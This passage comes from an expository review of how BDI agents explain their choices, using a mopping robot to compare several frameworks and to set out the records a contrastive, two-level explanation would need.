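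The researchers built this into SARL, an agent programming language, and tried it on the coffee agent. When asked why it chose the kitchen, the program reports that it rated the kitchen plan 30% and the other plans 0%. In the stored calculation, the kitchen plan scores 0.3 for bad coffee, 1 for costing nothing and 1 for an available staff card, which multiply to 0.3. The office plan scored 0 because Ann was out, but would have scored 0.5 if she had been in. This preference was part of the calculation that produced the choice, rather than inferred from the choice afterwards.

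TriQPAN could therefore explain why the mopping robot used the tank plan rather than the sink plan, and why it adopted each goal. But the 2024 version could not yet explain why an agent prefers one goal to another, a question Rodriguez and colleagues planned to add.

Their second example comes closer to a choice between goals. A drone looks for objects, and when its battery runs low, it heads back to base. It then detects another object but continues to base. The explanation given is that returning has priority. However, in the code the researchers show, the reason for recharging is a phrase the programmer typed next to the rule. If someone changed the rule and forgot to update the phrase, the explanation would be wrong.

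TriQPAN also requires that a decision have the same result whenever the trigger and information are the same. This helps to catch such errors, because anyone can rerun the decision and compare the result with the record. An owner could also change one piece of information, such as whether the technician is on duty, and see whether the robot still drops the goal of recharging.

*A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) uses "levels" differently, to mean levels of abstraction. Its framework explains an agent at several of these levels because a developer looking for a bug needs different information from an ordinary user. This helps both of them understand why the robot drove to the room. But making the explanation more or less technical does not add the alternative that the robot rejected. At any level of detail,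 contrasting mopping with recharging requires a record of both goals.

### Asking one question at a time

Dennis and Oren's dialogue method lets the user move between levels by asking further questions. The owner could ask why the robot drove to the room, learn that it was going to mop, and then ask what led it to mop. If the owner wrongly believes the technician is on duty, the dialogue can also reveal this mistake.

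A series of "why" questions, however, traces only the causes of what the robot did, from the drive to the plan, then to the goal of mopping, and then to the booking of the room. Recharging is not one of those causes, so the owner has to ask "Why not recharge?", and the robot can answer in a dialogue only if it has recorded an answer.

Montese discusses a "ladder of intentions" that arranges questions by level. Actions are at the bottom, followed by policies or plans, intentions, and the priorities among desires, with the designer's intentions at the top. Each level contains causes of the one below. To answer a contrastive question, the program also has to find the level at which the fact and the foil diverge. The room and the sink diverge at the choice of plan, and the room and the charger diverge at the choice of goal.

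The argumentation and status methods explain choices among several goals, so Montese goes slightly too far in reporting no known method that explains how agents reason about several intentions at once. But neither method connects the choice to the actions that follow.

### A two-level answer

None of these programs would give the owner a complete answer about the charger, but a person can write one by hand. Suppose that the robot has a rule that booked rooms come before deliveries. To the question "Why did you drive to the room rather than to the charger?", it could reply:

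"I chose to mop rather than recharge, so I first drove to the room. I could not do both by ten, because mopping takes 20 minutes and recharging would have taken 40 with the technician away. Booked rooms come before deliveries, so I mopped."

If the owner then asks why it did not go to the sink, the robot could add, "My tank held enough water, and I take the shorter plan when both would work."

The reply about the charger leaves out the water because an empty tank would not have sent the robot to the charger. The reply about the sink leaves out the technician, whose absence made no difference to how the robot mopped. To produce both replies, the robot would have to record the following when it makes its decisions:

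| Part of the answer | What the robot has to record |
|---|---|
| It chose to mop rather than recharge | The goals it considered, including the one it dropped |
| Driving to the room was the first step | The link from each action to its plan and goal, and the first steps of the plans for the dropped goal |
| It could not do both by ten | The deadline and the time needed for each pair of plans |
| The technician is away | The condition that ruled out the swap plan, and when the robot checked it |
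| Booked rooms come before deliveries | The rule that settled the conflict between the goals |
| It takes the shorter plan | The plans that were available and the rule for choosing among them |

For the answer to be faithful, the two rules have to be the ones that the program actually used.

The owner could check the rest by changing one record and rerunning the decision. If the technician were on duty, the robot should keep both goals, and it would need another record to explain why it did one before the other. If the tank were empty, the robot should still choose to mop, but drive to the sink first.
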